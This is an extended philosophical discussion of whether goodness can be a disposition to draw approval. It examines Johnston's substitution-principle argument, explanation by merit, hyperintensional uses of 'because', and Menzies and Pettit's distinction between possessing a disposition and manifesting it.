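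Johnston also makes an observation that is harder to accommodate. Most people feel revulsion at the thought of injuring someone, but they don't want to avoid injuring people only for as long as they feel this way. If the revulsion began to fade, they would have reason to try to restore it, whereas I have no reason to preserve an urge to turn doorknobs. A dispositional theorist can say that injuring people remains bad when my revulsion fades, because its badness depends on what people would feel under suitable conditions and not on my mood. But the earlier difficulty returns if everyone's dispositions change. The theorist then needs the word "actual" in the biconditional, with all the problems it brings.

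Johnston also argues that it would be bad for us to think of values as mere effects on our minds. He quotes Martin Buber's memory of stroking a horse as a boy. One day it struck Buber how much fun the stroking was, and he became conscious of his own hand. The next day the horse didn't raise its head for him, and he felt judged. Johnston thinks the boy had briefly stopped caring about the horse and started caring about his own pleasure, and that rival accounts of value encourage us to do this all the time. But a theory of what value consists in needn't imply anything about where we should direct our attention. A dispositional theorist can agree that the boy should have been thinking about the horse, and add that normal people would approve of this sort of attention.

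A dispositional account has its best chance with disgust. In *What's Really Disgusting*, Carman (2009) holds that disgustingness is a disposition to present experiences of disgust to us in certain situations. Rotting meat must have some feature of its own that gives it this disposition, but an account of what disgustingness is must also include the people who respond and the conditions they are in. Carman thinks it matters that we place disgustingness in the object. Someone cut by a knife might say "That's painful! Stop doing that to me!", while someone disgusted is more likely to say "That's disgusting! Take it away!" If disgust were only a feeling we projected on to a neutral world, ordinary talk about disgusting things would be mistaken. On her account it can be true, since the meat really has the disposition.

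She also argues against Johnston that if disgustingness were independent of us, we would expect to have some way of finding out about it other than feeling disgust, and we have none. This argument is weaker, because for most of history people could tell how fast a violin string was vibrating only by listening, even though the vibration didn't depend on them.

Johnston has a more technical objection to accounts like Carman's. Suppose that to be ethereally beautiful is to be disposed to present ethereal beauty to us. Then the property of ethereal beauty is built partly from itself, which he thinks is as impossible as a cake that is one of its own ingredients. A similar problem arises if the scene presents only a *mode of presentation* of the property, meaning a way the property appears to us. The mode would have to come before the property, because the property would be built partly from it,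 but a way of presenting the property can't come before the property itself.

Johnston concludes that the only coherent option is to say that the scene is disposed to cause a certain feeling that doesn't present anything. This makes beauty too much like the tea's power to cause hallucinations. Carman accepts that her account is circular but argues that the circle isn't vicious and that a circular account suits properties we can't separate from our experience of them.

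Vultures are drawn to carcasses that disgust us. On Carman's account, this is because the carcasses are disposed to disgust humans and not vultures. Johnston also grants that what is good for a vulture to sense isn't what is good for us to sense, but he holds that vultures may sense a real appeal in the carcass that we can't. The behaviour of vultures fits both views, which supports Wedgwood's complaint.

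If disgustingness is a disposition to disgust us, we can no longer say that rotting meat is disposed to disgust us because it is disgusting. This seems a small loss, because we can still say what it is about the meat that disgusts us. The question is whether we would lose more by treating goodness the same way.

### Harman's cat

Gilbert Harman argued in 1977 that moral facts don't help explain our moral beliefs. Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2022* (2022) sets out his best-known example. You see some hoodlums burning a cat and think, "That's wrong!" To explain why you think so, we need to suppose that you believe cruelty to animals is wrong, but not that it *is* wrong. By contrast, when a physicist sees a vapour trail in a cloud chamber, the best explanation of that observation is that a proton went through the chamber.

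Harman presents this as a point about observation, which is somewhat misleading. A Harvard University (2022) handout explains that he counts any belief that results directly from perception as an observation, so someone can "observe" what isn't true. The handout adds that a moral fact could meet his challenge by explaining a moral belief that wasn't an observation. According to MIT OpenCourseWare's *24.231 Ethics* (2009), Nicholas Sturgeon, Harman's main critic, reads the challenge broadly, so that moral facts would meet it if they helped to explain any of our moral beliefs or any of our observations, moral or not.

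Sturgeon argued that moral facts help explain what people do and believe. According to the test quoted in Peped's *Summary* of his paper, if an assumption is completely irrelevant to explaining a fact, then the fact would still have obtained, and we could have explained it just as well, had the assumption been false. Sturgeon supposes for the sake of argument that there are moral facts, and argues that they are relevant by this test. If Hitler hadn't been depraved, he wouldn't have ordered the murder of the Jews, and we wouldn't think him depraved. If slavery had been a less bad institution, the movement against it in the United States would have grown more slowly. And if the hoodlums you saw burning a cat had been doing nothing wrong, they wouldn't have been burning it, so you wouldn't have thought they were doing wrong.

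Harman's defenders can object that we should suppose the cat is still burned but that burning it isn't wrong, in which case you would still have thought it was. But on most views, any act exactly like this one in every other respect must also be wrong, so it is hard to know what we would be supposing.

Even if Sturgeon's test answers Harman, it doesn't establish Johnston's premise. A falling barometer doesn't cause storms, yet it is natural to say that if the barometer hadn't fallen, there would have been no storm, because the air pressure wouldn't have fallen either. Similarly, if the nurse's act had not been good, it would have had to be a different sort of act, and people would not have approved. This could be true whether goodness causes approval or merely accompanies whatever does. It is also true on the approval account, since if to be good is to be disposed to draw approval from normal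 people, then normal people wouldn't have been disposed to approve of the act had it not been good. The test therefore gives no reason to prefer Johnston's premise to the account he is attacking.

PhilPapers' *Moral Explanations* distinguishes several things that people might explain by citing moral facts, including the direction of a society's history, a particular event such as the end of slavery, and a person's moral belief. Injustice could help to explain a revolt by making people miserable, even if it never explained anyone's belief that it was unjust. It is a further claim that wrongness explains why we are disposed to disapprove of things. In *Moral facts and best explanations*, Leiter (2001) complains that no one has really shown that moral facts will figure in the best explanation of the world, and suggests that the dispute between Harman and Sturgeon may have drawn attention away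 from the question.

We can't dismiss goodness as an explanation simply because a more basic one is available. Lecture notes from the University of Notre Dame set out the argument that would do so. We can explain our feelings without mentioning values, and we should believe only in what our causal explanations need, so we have no reason to believe in values. Johnston answers that this principle would leave us believing only in whatever is explanatorily fundamental. It would even rule out our ancestors' life among other animals, which is where evolutionary explanations of disgust begin. (Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit's idea of "program explanation", on which a property can explain an effect by ensuring that some cause of it is present, suggests how goodness might explain something without competing with more basic causes.)

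Johnston adds that when we explain away an appearance of value, we usually take other values for granted. On a rough version of Freud's theory, a man comes to think a woman wonderful because he desires her and feels guilty about it. This explanation assumes that he really did find her appealing. In everyday life we explain away particular cases of approval, as when we learn that a critic praised a play because the director was a friend. Someone who replies "No, the critic liked it because it was good" is denying this explanation. It is much less clear that they are also stating what caused the critic to like the play.

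### Explaining approval by merit

McDowell's view suggests another possible reply. He is responding to Simon Blackburn, who offers a choice between treating the moral features of things as the parents of our feelings and treating them as their children. On the first option, values exist independently and we somehow perceive them, while on the second we project our feelings on to a world without values. McDowell proposes that they might instead be siblings, with neither coming first. He credits the idea to David Wiggins, who wrote that an adequate account would treat psychological states and their objects as "equal and reciprocal partners". One reason to follow Wiggins, given by Rossi and Tappolet (2016), is that it is hard to see how anyone could explain what admiration is without mentioning the admirable.

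Blackburn thinks that anyone who believes in moral facts must defend statements such as "If it hadn't been wrong, I wouldn't have come to think it was." He expects the defence to describe how the fact affects us. McDowell replies that it is enough to show that I wouldn't have come to think so without good reasons, and that I can use my other moral beliefs to judge whether the reasons are good. Similarly, if a cashier says that seven and five make twelve, we can explain this by saying that they do and that the cashier can add. This explains the answer even though the sum didn't act on the cashier's brain, because we expect someone who can add to give the correct answer.

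On this view, saying that people approve of the nurse's act because it is good means that the act *merits* their approval and that they can recognise this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitting Attitude Theories of Value* draws the same distinction between meriting an attitude and merely causing it. A lovable person is someone who merits love, not just someone whom people do or could love.

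Such explanations work only if some responses are better supported than others. McDowell considers Alasdair MacIntyre's claim that in modern moral argument we can no longer distinguish giving people reasons from manipulating them. If MacIntyre is right, all we can learn from "they approved because it was good" is that someone got them to approve. McDowell thinks we can't rule this out in advance, and that we have to criticise some of our reasons in the light of others and see how much survives. Similarly, he suggests that we might work out which senses of humour are more discerning by thinking about what is really funny. He admits that people who do this risk passing off their own taste as the standard.

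We can also ask what sort of fact it is that a thing merits a response. J. L. Mackie had argued that objective values would be utterly strange things. McDowell answered by comparing values to colours, but López de Sa (2006), in *Values vs. secondary qualities*, finds a tension in this answer. On one interpretation it vindicates realism about value but leaves Mackie's argument unanswered, while on another it answers Mackie but puts the realism in doubt. Merit seems to raise the same problem. Either meriting approval is more than being disposed to draw it, in which case the question is what more it involves, or it is nothing more and we are back with the approval account.

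### Whether Johnston's argument survives

Johnston's substitution principle covers only empirical explanations. If "because it is good" means only that the response is justified, the principle doesn't apply, and the argument fails without it.

However, the justification alone doesn't explain why anyone approves, since many kind acts merit approval and get none. To explain the approval, we also have to say that people are sensitive to merit, just as we had to say that the cashier can add. Whether people are sensitive to merit is an empirical matter, so Johnston can treat the whole explanation as empirical and apply his principle to it. If to be good is to merit approval, the substitution yields "people are disposed to approve of the act because it merits approval", which isn't empty. But if to be good is to be disposed to draw approval, the substitution yields the same empty statement as before.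 Explanation by merit therefore lets McDowell and Wiggins avoid Johnston's objection, but it doesn't help a defender of the approval account.

A defender of the approval account might divide the explanation into two claims. Normal people would approve of the nurse's act because it relieved someone's fear, and they would be right to approve. The first claim is a causal explanation that doesn't mention goodness, and the second only endorses their approval. This is a natural way to understand many remarks about goodness, and it avoids Johnston's argument because the relief of fear now explains the approval. But the approval account makes the endorsement trivial. If whatever normal people approve of under suitable conditions is good, then to say that they are right to approve is only to say that they approve. The account can distinguish good approval from bad when people are biased or misinformed,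 but it gives no informative answer to whether normal people in suitable conditions are right.

Svavarsdóttir discusses a related difficulty, the "So what?" objection. We ask whether a thing is valuable when we want to examine our attachment to it. If the answer is that the thing is disposed to draw a certain response from us, we can reply, "So what?" She suggests that a dispositional theorist should rethink the purpose of the question. If we only wanted the correct answer, we would be glad to get it from an oracle. But a reader who wonders aloud who the killer is on the first page of a thriller doesn't want to be told. Similarly, when we ask whether our work or hobbies have value, perhaps we mainly want to go through the thinking and feeling that the question calls for. The question then has a point even if the answer is a fact about our dispositions. This suggestion fits less well when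 someone has to decide whether to give up a career, because that person would be very glad to get the answer from an oracle.

### A parallel argument about merit

An account that defines goodness by merit may face a missing explanation of its own. According to *fitting attitude* theories, things have value because they merit certain responses. We can construct an argument against them on Johnston's model:

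1. It is a priori and necessary that x is good if and only if x merits approval.
2. Some things merit approval because they are good.
3. If two statements are equivalent a priori and necessarily, putting one for the other cannot turn a true explanation of why something merits approval into a solecism.
4. So it is not a solecism to say that some things merit approval because they merit approval.
5. But that is a solecism.
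6. So it is not both a priori and necessary that x is good if and only if x merits approval.

The second premise has some intuitive support. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that it is tempting to say that if something is fitting to value, this is precisely because it is valuable. T. M. Scanlon's "buck-passing" account gives a reason to resist this claim. For Scanlon, to be valuable is to have other properties that provide reasons to respond favourably. On this view, the nurse's act merits approval because it relieved someone's fear, and its goodness isn't a further reason to approve of it. A compromise is that its goodness does provide a reason, but one that derives from the relief of fear and adds no weight to it.

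(Scanlon's talk of reasons has a well-known problem. If a demon will kill you unless you value a cup of mud, you have an excellent reason to value it, but the mud is still worthless. The first premise is therefore more plausible if "merits approval" means that the thing itself is worthy of approval, whatever anyone might gain by approving.)

The third premise faces a more serious objection. Leaving aside aunts by marriage, "Anna is an aunt because she is a woman whose brother or sister has a child" is a good constitutive explanation. It is also a priori and necessary that she is an aunt if and only if she is a woman whose brother or sister has a child. But if we substitute one for the other, we get "Anna is an aunt because she is an aunt", which explains nothing. So substitution can ruin a good constitutive explanation. "It merits approval because it is good" looks like a constitutive explanation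 too, since the act's goodness is supposed to be what makes it merit approval. So even if Johnston's principle holds for empirical explanations, it doesn't extend to this argument.

The two sides can still disagree about whether goodness or meriting approval comes first. If things merit approval because they are good, they can't also be good because they merit approval, at least if "because" has the same sense in both. Fitting attitude theorists say that merit comes first. The Encyclopedia notes that this counts against treating goodness and merit as the same property, since nothing holds in virtue of itself. Wiggins and McDowell give priority to neither, but they may then have to accept as a brute fact that good things always merit approval, which a fitting attitude theorist can explain. Justin D'Arms and Daniel Jacobson have recently tried to ground values in human sentiments while also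 treating facts about value as fundamental. *The alchemists* (2025) raises similar doubts about whether they can do what they promise, which it compares to alchemy.

One can also argue against fitting attitude theories without the third premise. Orsi and Garcia (2021), in *The explanatory objection to the fitting attitude analysis of value*, compare what explains a thing's value with what explains why a response to it is fitting. As Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen (2020) put it when discussing the objection in *Explaining value*, desire fits what is desirable and admiration fits what is admirable. So to explain why an act merits admiration and not, say, envy, we have to mention the nature of admiration as well as the nature of the act. But the nature of admiration doesn't seem to be part of what makes the act good. If goodness and merit have different explanations, it is hard to see how they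 could be the same thing.

One reply is that the nature of the response is an *enabling condition* of the thing's value. It has to be in place, but it doesn't make the thing valuable, much as a match needs oxygen to light but striking it is what lights it. In a later paper, Garcia and Orsi answer that value and merit still have different explanations if the nature of the response merely enables the value but helps to explain the merit in some other way.

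The same comparison can be used against the approval account. The nurse's act is disposed to draw approval partly because of what normal people are like, as we could confirm by studying them. But most of us wouldn't list facts about normal people among the things that made the act good. A defender of the account has to say either that these facts are background conditions, like the oxygen, or that they do help make the act good and we have overlooked this.

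## Whether equivalent statements explain the same things

Someone who agrees that things are disposed to draw approval because they are good could still resist Johnston's argument by rejecting his substitution principle. Without that principle, Johnston couldn't replace "is good" with "is disposed to draw approval" after the word "because".

### Why the principle is tempting

What explains a thing doesn't seem to depend on how we word the explanation. If a school closed because it snowed, a French speaker can explain the closure equally well in French. More generally, two statements with the same *content*, meaning that they express the same claim, should explain the same things.

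Johnston's principle goes further, because it covers any statements that are equivalent a priori and necessarily, even if they differ in meaning. It is still tempting, because the statements are true in exactly the same possible situations, and we can know this without observation. So it is hard to see how an observation could show that one of them explained some event and the other didn't.

Johnston doesn't need the whole principle, however. In his argument, the statement he puts after "because" is the same one that he is trying to explain. So he needs only this:

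> If P and R are equivalent a priori and necessarily, then "R because P" is not a true empirical explanation.

This follows from the principle, since replacing P with R would give "R because R", which is a misuse of "because". A critic might therefore refute the full principle without refuting the argument. To refute the argument, the critic needs a case in which one statement empirically explains another that is necessarily and a priori equivalent to it.

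### Miller's objection

In *Objectivity Disfigured*, Miller objected to the argument. According to Yates, Miller's objection is that the substitution principle is plausible only if we treat response-dependent biconditionals as identities of content, which they aren't meant to be.

Two statements can be provably equivalent without meaning the same thing. For example, we can prove, without measuring anything, that a triangle has three equal sides if and only if it has three equal angles. But "its sides are equal" is about lengths, while "its angles are equal" is not. A pupil can understand both, believe that the sides are equal, and still wonder about the angles. "The act is good" and "the act is disposed to draw approval" may be related in this way. If so, we can't justify replacing one with the other on the grounds that they mean the same thing.

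Not every defender of a response-dependent account can use this reply. Lewis offers his theory as a definition of "value", which comes close to claiming that the word and its definition have the same content. The reply better suits philosophers who think we can understand goodness and approval only together, as McDowell suggests may be true of the funny and amusement. They can use a biconditional to show how the two concepts are connected without reducing either to the other.

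### Equivalent statements that come apart

Miller's objection would have little force if equivalent statements always explained the same things, even when their contents differed. Schnieder (2011) argues in *A Logic for ‘Because’* that equivalent statements can explain different things. Take the set whose only member is the number 2. It contains a prime number because it contains 2 and 2 is prime. That this set contains a prime number and that there are infinitely many primes are both necessary truths, so they are necessarily equivalent. If we could always swap necessary equivalents, we could conclude that there are infinitely many primes because this set contains 2 and 2 is prime, which is not the reason. Philosophers call a word like "because" *hyperintensional*, meaning that swapping necessary equivalents within its scope can turn a true sentence into a false one.

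Another of his examples is closer to Johnston's argument. If snow is white, then it is true that snow is white because snow is white, and not the other way round. Trueman (2022) observes in *Truth without Dependence* that the underlying idea, that truth depends on the world, is among the least controversial in the philosophy of truth. Yet "snow is white" and "it is true that snow is white" are necessarily equivalent, and someone who understands both can't reasonably accept one and doubt the other. If we replace the first with the second after "because", we get "it is true that snow is white because it is true that snow is white", which fails as an explanation.

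Schnieder builds a formal logic around such differences. His guiding idea is that a sentence formed with "and", "or" or "not" is true or false because of the truth or falsity of the sentences inside it. So if it is raining, his rules let us infer that it is raining or snowing *because* it is raining. They also let us infer that, because it is raining, it is not the case that it isn't raining. This double negative is logically equivalent to "it is raining", but another rule excludes the reverse explanation, since explanations don't run both ways.

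Schnieder proves that his rules for "because" never lead to a contradiction, even though they treat logically equivalent statements differently. His proof gives "because" an artificial interpretation, on which "A because B" is true whenever A and B are both true and A contains more symbols than B. He doesn't suggest that this is what "because" means, but it is enough to show that the rules are consistent.

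Discussions of *grounding*, the relation between a fact and the more basic facts it holds in virtue of, rely on similar pairs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hyperintensionality* (2021) gives the example of the set containing Socrates and Plato. The set exists because the two men do, and not vice versa, although neither the set nor the pair of men could exist without the other.

### When even the content is the same

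*A Puzzle About 'Because'* (Schnieder 2010) raises a difficulty even for the view that two statements explain the same things when they have exactly the same content. Many philosophers, including Johnston and Miller, accept sentences like "Donald is a bachelor because he is an unmarried man". But if "bachelor" and "unmarried man" are synonyms, both halves of the sentence say the same thing, and nothing explains itself. The explanation of why Anna is an aunt raises the same puzzle.

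Schnieder considers several replies. One is to allow that some explanations run both ways. This doesn't help, because we accept "Donald is a bachelor because he is an unmarried man" and reject "Donald is an unmarried man because he is a bachelor". If only content mattered, the two sentences couldn't differ in truth. Another reply is that we really mean that people correctly *call* Donald a bachelor because he is an unmarried man. But this is contingent, since English speakers might have called bachelors "Freds", whereas it seems necessary that a bachelor is a bachelor because he is an unmarried man.

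We could also say that "bachelor" and "unmarried man" differ slightly in content, but then it would be hard to explain how anyone could introduce a word as an exact abbreviation of a phrase. Schnieder tentatively prefers to say that the truth of a "because" sentence depends on how its words present their content as well as on the content itself. "Unmarried man", unlike "bachelor", shows how the idea is built from simpler ones.

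If Schnieder is right, we can't always swap two statements after "because", even if they have the same content. But this doesn't rescue the approval account. That account treats "good" as short for "disposed to draw approval from normal people under suitable conditions", so Schnieder's view supports the explanation "it is good because it is disposed to draw approval". Johnston's premise is the reverse, "it is disposed to draw approval because it is good", which is like saying "Donald is an unmarried man because he is a bachelor".

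### Whether these cases refute Johnston

All these cases would refute the substitution principle if it applied to every use of "because". Johnston limits it to empirical explanations, but it isn't obvious which explanations count as empirical. We can know that "it is true that snow is white because snow is white" only if somebody has looked at some snow. If an empirical explanation is simply one that we need observation to know, then this one is empirical and the principle is false.

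Johnston must therefore mean that we need observation to discover the *connection* between the two halves. A 1993 passage that Schnieder quotes supports this reading. In it, Johnston distinguishes the "because" of "conceptual articulation", as in the sentence about bachelors, and denies that such sentences convey empirical information about how one fact depends on another. Similarly, once we know that snow is white, we don't need to learn anything else about the world to know why it is true that snow is white.

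Schnieder's logic is also meant for non-causal explanations, and he leaves open whether it applies to causal ones. "Because" might have a separate meaning in causal explanations, or it might have a single meaning that covers several kinds of explanation, as "mammal" covers several kinds of animal. If it has a single meaning, we should expect causal explanations to show some of the same sensitivity.

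Equivalent statements don't always seem to explain the same things. Suppose Eve leaves Adam standing in a café, expecting him to sit down, and comes back to find him standing in the same spot. She is surprised because he is still *standing* there, not because he is still standing *there*. On a common view, the words "he is still standing there" say the same thing with either emphasis, yet changing the emphasis seems to turn a true explanation into a false one.

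Suppose, as another example, that a machine in a toy factory measures the sides of wooden triangles and sends those with equal sides to a red bin. A triangle lands in the red bin because its sides are equal. It is false, or at least misleading, to say that it lands there because its angles are equal, since the machine never measures angles. So observing how the machine works can help us choose between explanations that are equivalent a priori.

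If we take these judgements at face value, they refute the stronger 1993 principle that the new explanation must be true. They don't refute the 1991 principle that it only has to avoid being a solecism, because we can't tell what Eve expected, or what the machine measures, just by understanding the sentences.

Cases that add a trivial truth are more awkward. Suppose a bridge fell because its bolts had rusted. "Its bolts had rusted" is a priori and necessarily equivalent to "its bolts had rusted, and seven and five make twelve". If every part of an explanation has to be relevant, then it is false that the bridge fell because its bolts had rusted and seven and five make twelve. It even seems false a priori, since we don't need to inspect a bridge to know that arithmetic doesn't make bridges fall. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has a similar example about Richard Neville, the Kingmaker.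 His actions made Edward a king, but we hesitate to say that they made Edward a king who was identical to himself.

Johnston could reply that the addition makes the explanation clumsy but not false. If that reply is wrong, he has to narrow the principle to exclude such additions. His argument would still work with the narrower principle, because "disposed to draw approval" isn't simply "good" with some arithmetic added.

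The example of a carpenter's frame casts doubt on the argument's assumption that necessarily and a priori equivalent statements explain the same things. Suppose a carpenter cuts three strips of wood to the same length and joins them at the ends to make a triangle. Its angles are equal because its sides are equal. If she had set the angles first and then fitted the sides to them, it would be more natural to say that the sides are equal because the angles are. Which explanation is right depends on how she made the frame, and that is an empirical matter. But "its sides are equal" and "its angles are equal" are equivalent a priori and necessarily. Replacing the first with the second turns the original explanation into "its angles are equal because its angles are equal", which explains nothing.

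Johnston could divide this explanation in two. Observation tells us that the carpenter cut the strips to the same length, which isn't equivalent to anything about angles, and geometry does the rest. This is a reasonable reply, but it isn't clear that the ordinary sentence about the frame is false or incomplete without it. (The search for counterexamples has a history of its own. McFarland (1999), in *Mark Johnston's substitution principle*, discusses another candidate.)

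A defender of the approval account would struggle to use the frame example, however. The carpenter can make the sides equal without attending to the angles, and we can then prove that the angles are equal too. For goodness to be similar, we would need to describe a way of making an act good without mentioning approval, and then reason from that description to the conclusion that normal people would approve, but the approval account offers only the biconditional.

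### Whether we can trust these judgements

Timothy Williamson thinks many of the judgements behind such examples are unreliable. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he holds that, as a rule of thumb, we accept "A because B" when we believe both A and B and find B a good answer to "Why A?" This leads us to accept "Vera is a vixen because she is a female fox" and reject the reverse. But "vixen" and "female fox" are synonyms, so he argues that the two sentences express the same proposition and can't differ in truth. In his view, we prefer the first only because we like to explain the less familiar by the more familiar.

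If the rule misleads us about vixens, it may also mislead us about snow and truth. Williamson says that philosophers who complicate their theories to fit such judgements are like scientists who overfit a model to bad data. Schnieder would reply that "because" is sensitive to the difference in wording, so the sentences about Vera can differ in truth. The Encyclopedia's January 2026 revision lists many other replies to Williamson, but most concern his claims about "if", not "because".

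Williamson's view makes the substitution principle easier to defend, but it also weakens Johnston's other premise. If someone asks why people would approve of the nurse's act, "because it was good" is a better answer than "because they would approve of it". On Williamson's account of how we judge explanations, we would accept the first and reject the second even if they meant the same thing. A defender of the approval account could therefore hold that both explanations are equally empty and that "because it was good" only seems true. This would at least explain why so many people find Johnston's premise plausible.

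### Yates's reply to Miller

Yates thinks Miller's objection misses the point. He agrees that an account can be response-dependent without being reductive, but he doubts that anyone could know the biconditional a priori if it isn't an identity of content. Unless the disposition to draw approval is part of our basic understanding of "good", it isn't clear how we could learn, just by thinking, that all and only good things have it. And if that disposition is what we understand by "good", then the biconditional does identify the contents, and the swap is as plausible as Miller requires.

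Miller's objection would then never help an account that Johnston's argument threatens. A reductive account can be a priori, but it identifies the contents of the biconditional's two sides, so the objection would not help it. A non-reductive account, which uses "good" on both sides, avoids that identity, but it is probably not a priori, and Johnston's argument applies only to a priori biconditionals.

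We can prove a priori that a triangle has equal sides if and only if it has equal angles, even though "equal sides" and "equal angles" differ in content. This is a problem for Yates, because it shows that a biconditional can be a priori without identifying contents. Yates's reply therefore works better as a challenge than as a refutation. Anyone who says that the biconditional for goodness is a priori, but not an identity of content, should explain how we know it, and it is hard to imagine what a proof would look like.

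Pettit's theory suggests a different answer. On this theory, we first learn "red" from examples, relying on how red things look to us. Later we learn to withhold judgement when people disagree, and to discount the conditions that regularly lead to disagreement. Normal conditions are those we do not learn to discount. Pettit claims that people who understand this practice can know a priori that things are red if and only if they would look red in normal conditions. One could tell a similar story about "good". Children learn the word from cases that they and the people around them approve of, and later learn to discount the approval of people who have been flattered or misled.

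Yates doesn't dispute Pettit's claim, but he thinks that on this theory we know a priori only that the biconditional holds if we acquire the concept in this way and the word picks out a property at all. Whether we do acquire it in this way seems to be a question for psychology. The theory also leaves open which property the word picks out. According to *Response-Dependence Theories*, an account of this kind avoids Johnston's difficulty. But it doesn't support the claim that goodness consists in a disposition to draw approval, which a defender of the approval account wanted to make.

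"Good" also probably doesn't have the same content as "disposed to draw approval". Words such as "praiseworthy" and "blameworthy" mention a response, and Smith (2024), in *On the Metaphysics of Relation-Response Properties*, argues that we should take this seriously when we theorise about the properties they name. "Good" doesn't mention a response. The content could still be the same, since "bachelor" means "unmarried man" without mentioning marriage. But people who know what "good" means have argued since Plato about how goodness relates to approval, whereas people who know what "bachelor" means rarely need persuading that bachelors are unmarried.

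### The choice for the approval account

Defenders of the approval account could accept that "good" and "disposed to draw approval" have the same content, which is the natural choice for anyone who, like Lewis, wants to define what a word already means. They should then allow Johnston to swap the two phrases in empirical explanations, because the cases where swapping statements with the same content causes trouble are either non-causal or produce explanations that are false but not solecisms. To resist his argument, they would have to deny that things are disposed to draw approval because they are good, or find an ambiguity in that claim.

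Alternatively, they could deny that the contents are the same and still insist that the biconditional is a priori. They would then have to explain how we know it. They would also need a reason to think that goodness can empirically explain a disposition that necessarily accompanies it, and so far the carpenter's frame is the nearest thing to a precedent.

Finally, defenders of a response-dependent account could give up the claim that the biconditional is a priori and present it as a discovery, like the discovery that water is H₂O. The substitution principle would then no longer apply, but they would need evidence that the good things are the things disposed to draw approval. To collect that evidence, they would need a way to recognise good things without already assuming the account.

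## Having a disposition and showing it

An approval theorist can accept Johnston's substitution principle, let "good" mean "disposed to draw approval", and still hope that Johnston's other premise is ambiguous. Peter Menzies and Philip Pettit defended this kind of reply for colour in "Found: The Missing Explanation" (1993). They argue that "things are disposed to look red because they are red" can answer either of two questions, and that Johnston's substitution makes only one of the answers empty. They don't dispute the substitution principle, though Miller later did in *Objectivity Disfigured*.

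### Two questions about one disposition

Suppose someone asks why Sam is disposed to sneeze around cats. We might answer that his immune system makes antibodies to a protein in cats' saliva, or that he is allergic to cats. Only the first answer explains how Sam comes to have the disposition, because being allergic to cats is more or less the same as being disposed to react to them in this way. But the second is a good answer for someone who has just seen Sam sneeze and wonders whether he has a cold.

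Menzies and Pettit think that "Why is x disposed to look red to normal observers in normal conditions?" is ambiguous in the same way. As Yates explains, it can be a question about *possession* (why x has this disposition and not some other), which we would answer by describing the disposition's ground. It can also be a question about *manifestation* (why x looks red when the circumstances are right).

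On the possession reading, Johnston's premise is:

> Some things have the disposition to look red to normal observers in normal conditions because they are red.

If being red is having that disposition, we can rewrite this as "some things have the disposition to look red because they have the disposition to look red", which is a solecism. On the manifestation reading, the premise is:

> Some things look red to normal observers in normal conditions because they are red.

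This becomes "some things look red to normal observers in normal conditions because they are disposed to look red to normal observers in normal conditions". A thing can look red without being disposed to, so the words after "because" don't just repeat the words before it. The shy chameleon, which is green but blushes whenever someone is about to look at it, looks red to everyone who sees it in daylight, but not because it is disposed to look red. We would have to study the animal to find this out, so the rewritten explanation isn't a solecism.

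Yates argues that the biconditional concerns what it is to have the disposition, so Johnston reaches a solecism only if his premise is also about having it. But his support for the premise is that we see the redness of things, which seems to show only that things look red because they are red. Menzies and Pettit can therefore agree that we see redness and still keep the biconditional.

The English sentence may not have both meanings. "Why is the glass disposed to break?" sounds like a question about what the glass is made of, and someone who wanted to know why it broke would ask "Why did the glass break?" But the reply doesn't depend on this. If Johnston's premise can only be about having the disposition, Menzies and Pettit can say that he hasn't given us enough reason to believe it, and that we find it plausible because we confuse it with a true explanation of why things look red.

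### Explaining approval both ways

We can divide Johnston's premise about goodness in the same way. For the nurse who stayed late with a frightened patient, the possession reading is:

> The nurse's act has the disposition to draw approval from normal people under suitable conditions because it is good.

The manifestation reading is:

> Normal people who consider the nurse's act under suitable conditions approve of it because it is good.

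On the approval account, the explanation of why the act has the disposition becomes "it has the disposition to draw approval because it has the disposition to draw approval". The explanation of why people approve becomes "they approve because the act is disposed to draw approval from normal people under suitable conditions". This second explanation is not very informative, but it does rule out the possibility that the people who considered the nurse's act approved only because they were in such high spirits that they would have approved of anything.

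The rewritten explanation also serves the usual purpose of saying "because it was good". We might say that a critic liked a play because it was good, and not because the director was a friend. The approval theorist can take this to mean that the critic liked it because it is the sort of play normal people approve of when they have seen it and have nothing to gain. This rules out favouritism just as firmly, and "nauseating" explains sickness in the same way.

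The approval theorist can say that the nurse's act is disposed to draw approval because it relieved someone's fear. Each question then has an informative answer, so no explanation seems to be missing.

The approval theorist can extend this reply to a kindness that nobody ever hears about. We want to say that people would have approved of it because it was good. Since no one did approve, this may seem to explain only the disposition to approve. But we also say that a wine glass nobody ever dropped would have broken if someone had dropped it, because it was fragile. We mean that if it had broken, its fragility would have been part of the reason, not that its fragility explains why it was disposed to break. The approval theorist can likewise say that if people had approved of the kindness, its goodness would have been part of the reason.

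### What sensing a quality requires

Johnston answered in "Are Manifest Qualities Response-Dependent?", the opening article of The Monist's *Secondary Qualities Generalized* (1998), an issue for which Menzies was the advisory editor and to which Pettit also contributed. According to Yates, Johnston spends much of the paper arguing that we can sense redness only if the possession reading of his premise is true. On this view, it isn't enough that tomatoes look red because they are red. Their redness must also explain why they are disposed to look red. Yates points out that Johnston needs this argument only because he accepts that dispositions explain their manifestations. (Some philosophers deny that dispositions cause anything. If they are right, "it looks red because it is disposed to look red" may be false even though it isn't a solecism.)

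Carman traces Johnston's demand to a view of sensing as *receptivity*, a way of taking in how things already are in the world. For example, a room at 20 degrees is disposed to make any working thermometer read 20, whether or not anyone brings one in, and it has this disposition because it is at 20 degrees. If being at 20 degrees consisted in having that disposition, the explanation would be empty, and it would be odd to say that thermometers measured anything. Johnston thinks that our senses must likewise respond to something that explains our readiness to respond.

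We might also doubt that anyone can sense a disposition at all. McGinn, in *Dispositions and Perception*, observes that we can see that salt is white, but we can stare at it for as long as we like without seeing that it is soluble. We have to put it in water to find that out. He says this is because solubility concerns what will or would happen, which we can't see.

However, the salt is dry while we stare at it, so it isn't showing its solubility. If the tomato's redness is a disposition to look red, the tomato shows that disposition whenever someone looks at it in daylight, just as the salt shows its solubility when we put it in water.

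We do seem to sense some dispositions. Stickiness is plausibly a disposition to cling to things, and we can feel how sticky jam is. Stickiness also meets Johnston's condition, since jam's disposition to cling to our fingers explains why it is disposed to *feel* sticky to us. So Johnston's objection must be that the dispositional account identifies redness with a disposition to produce the very experience by which we are supposed to sense it, not just that it makes redness a disposition.

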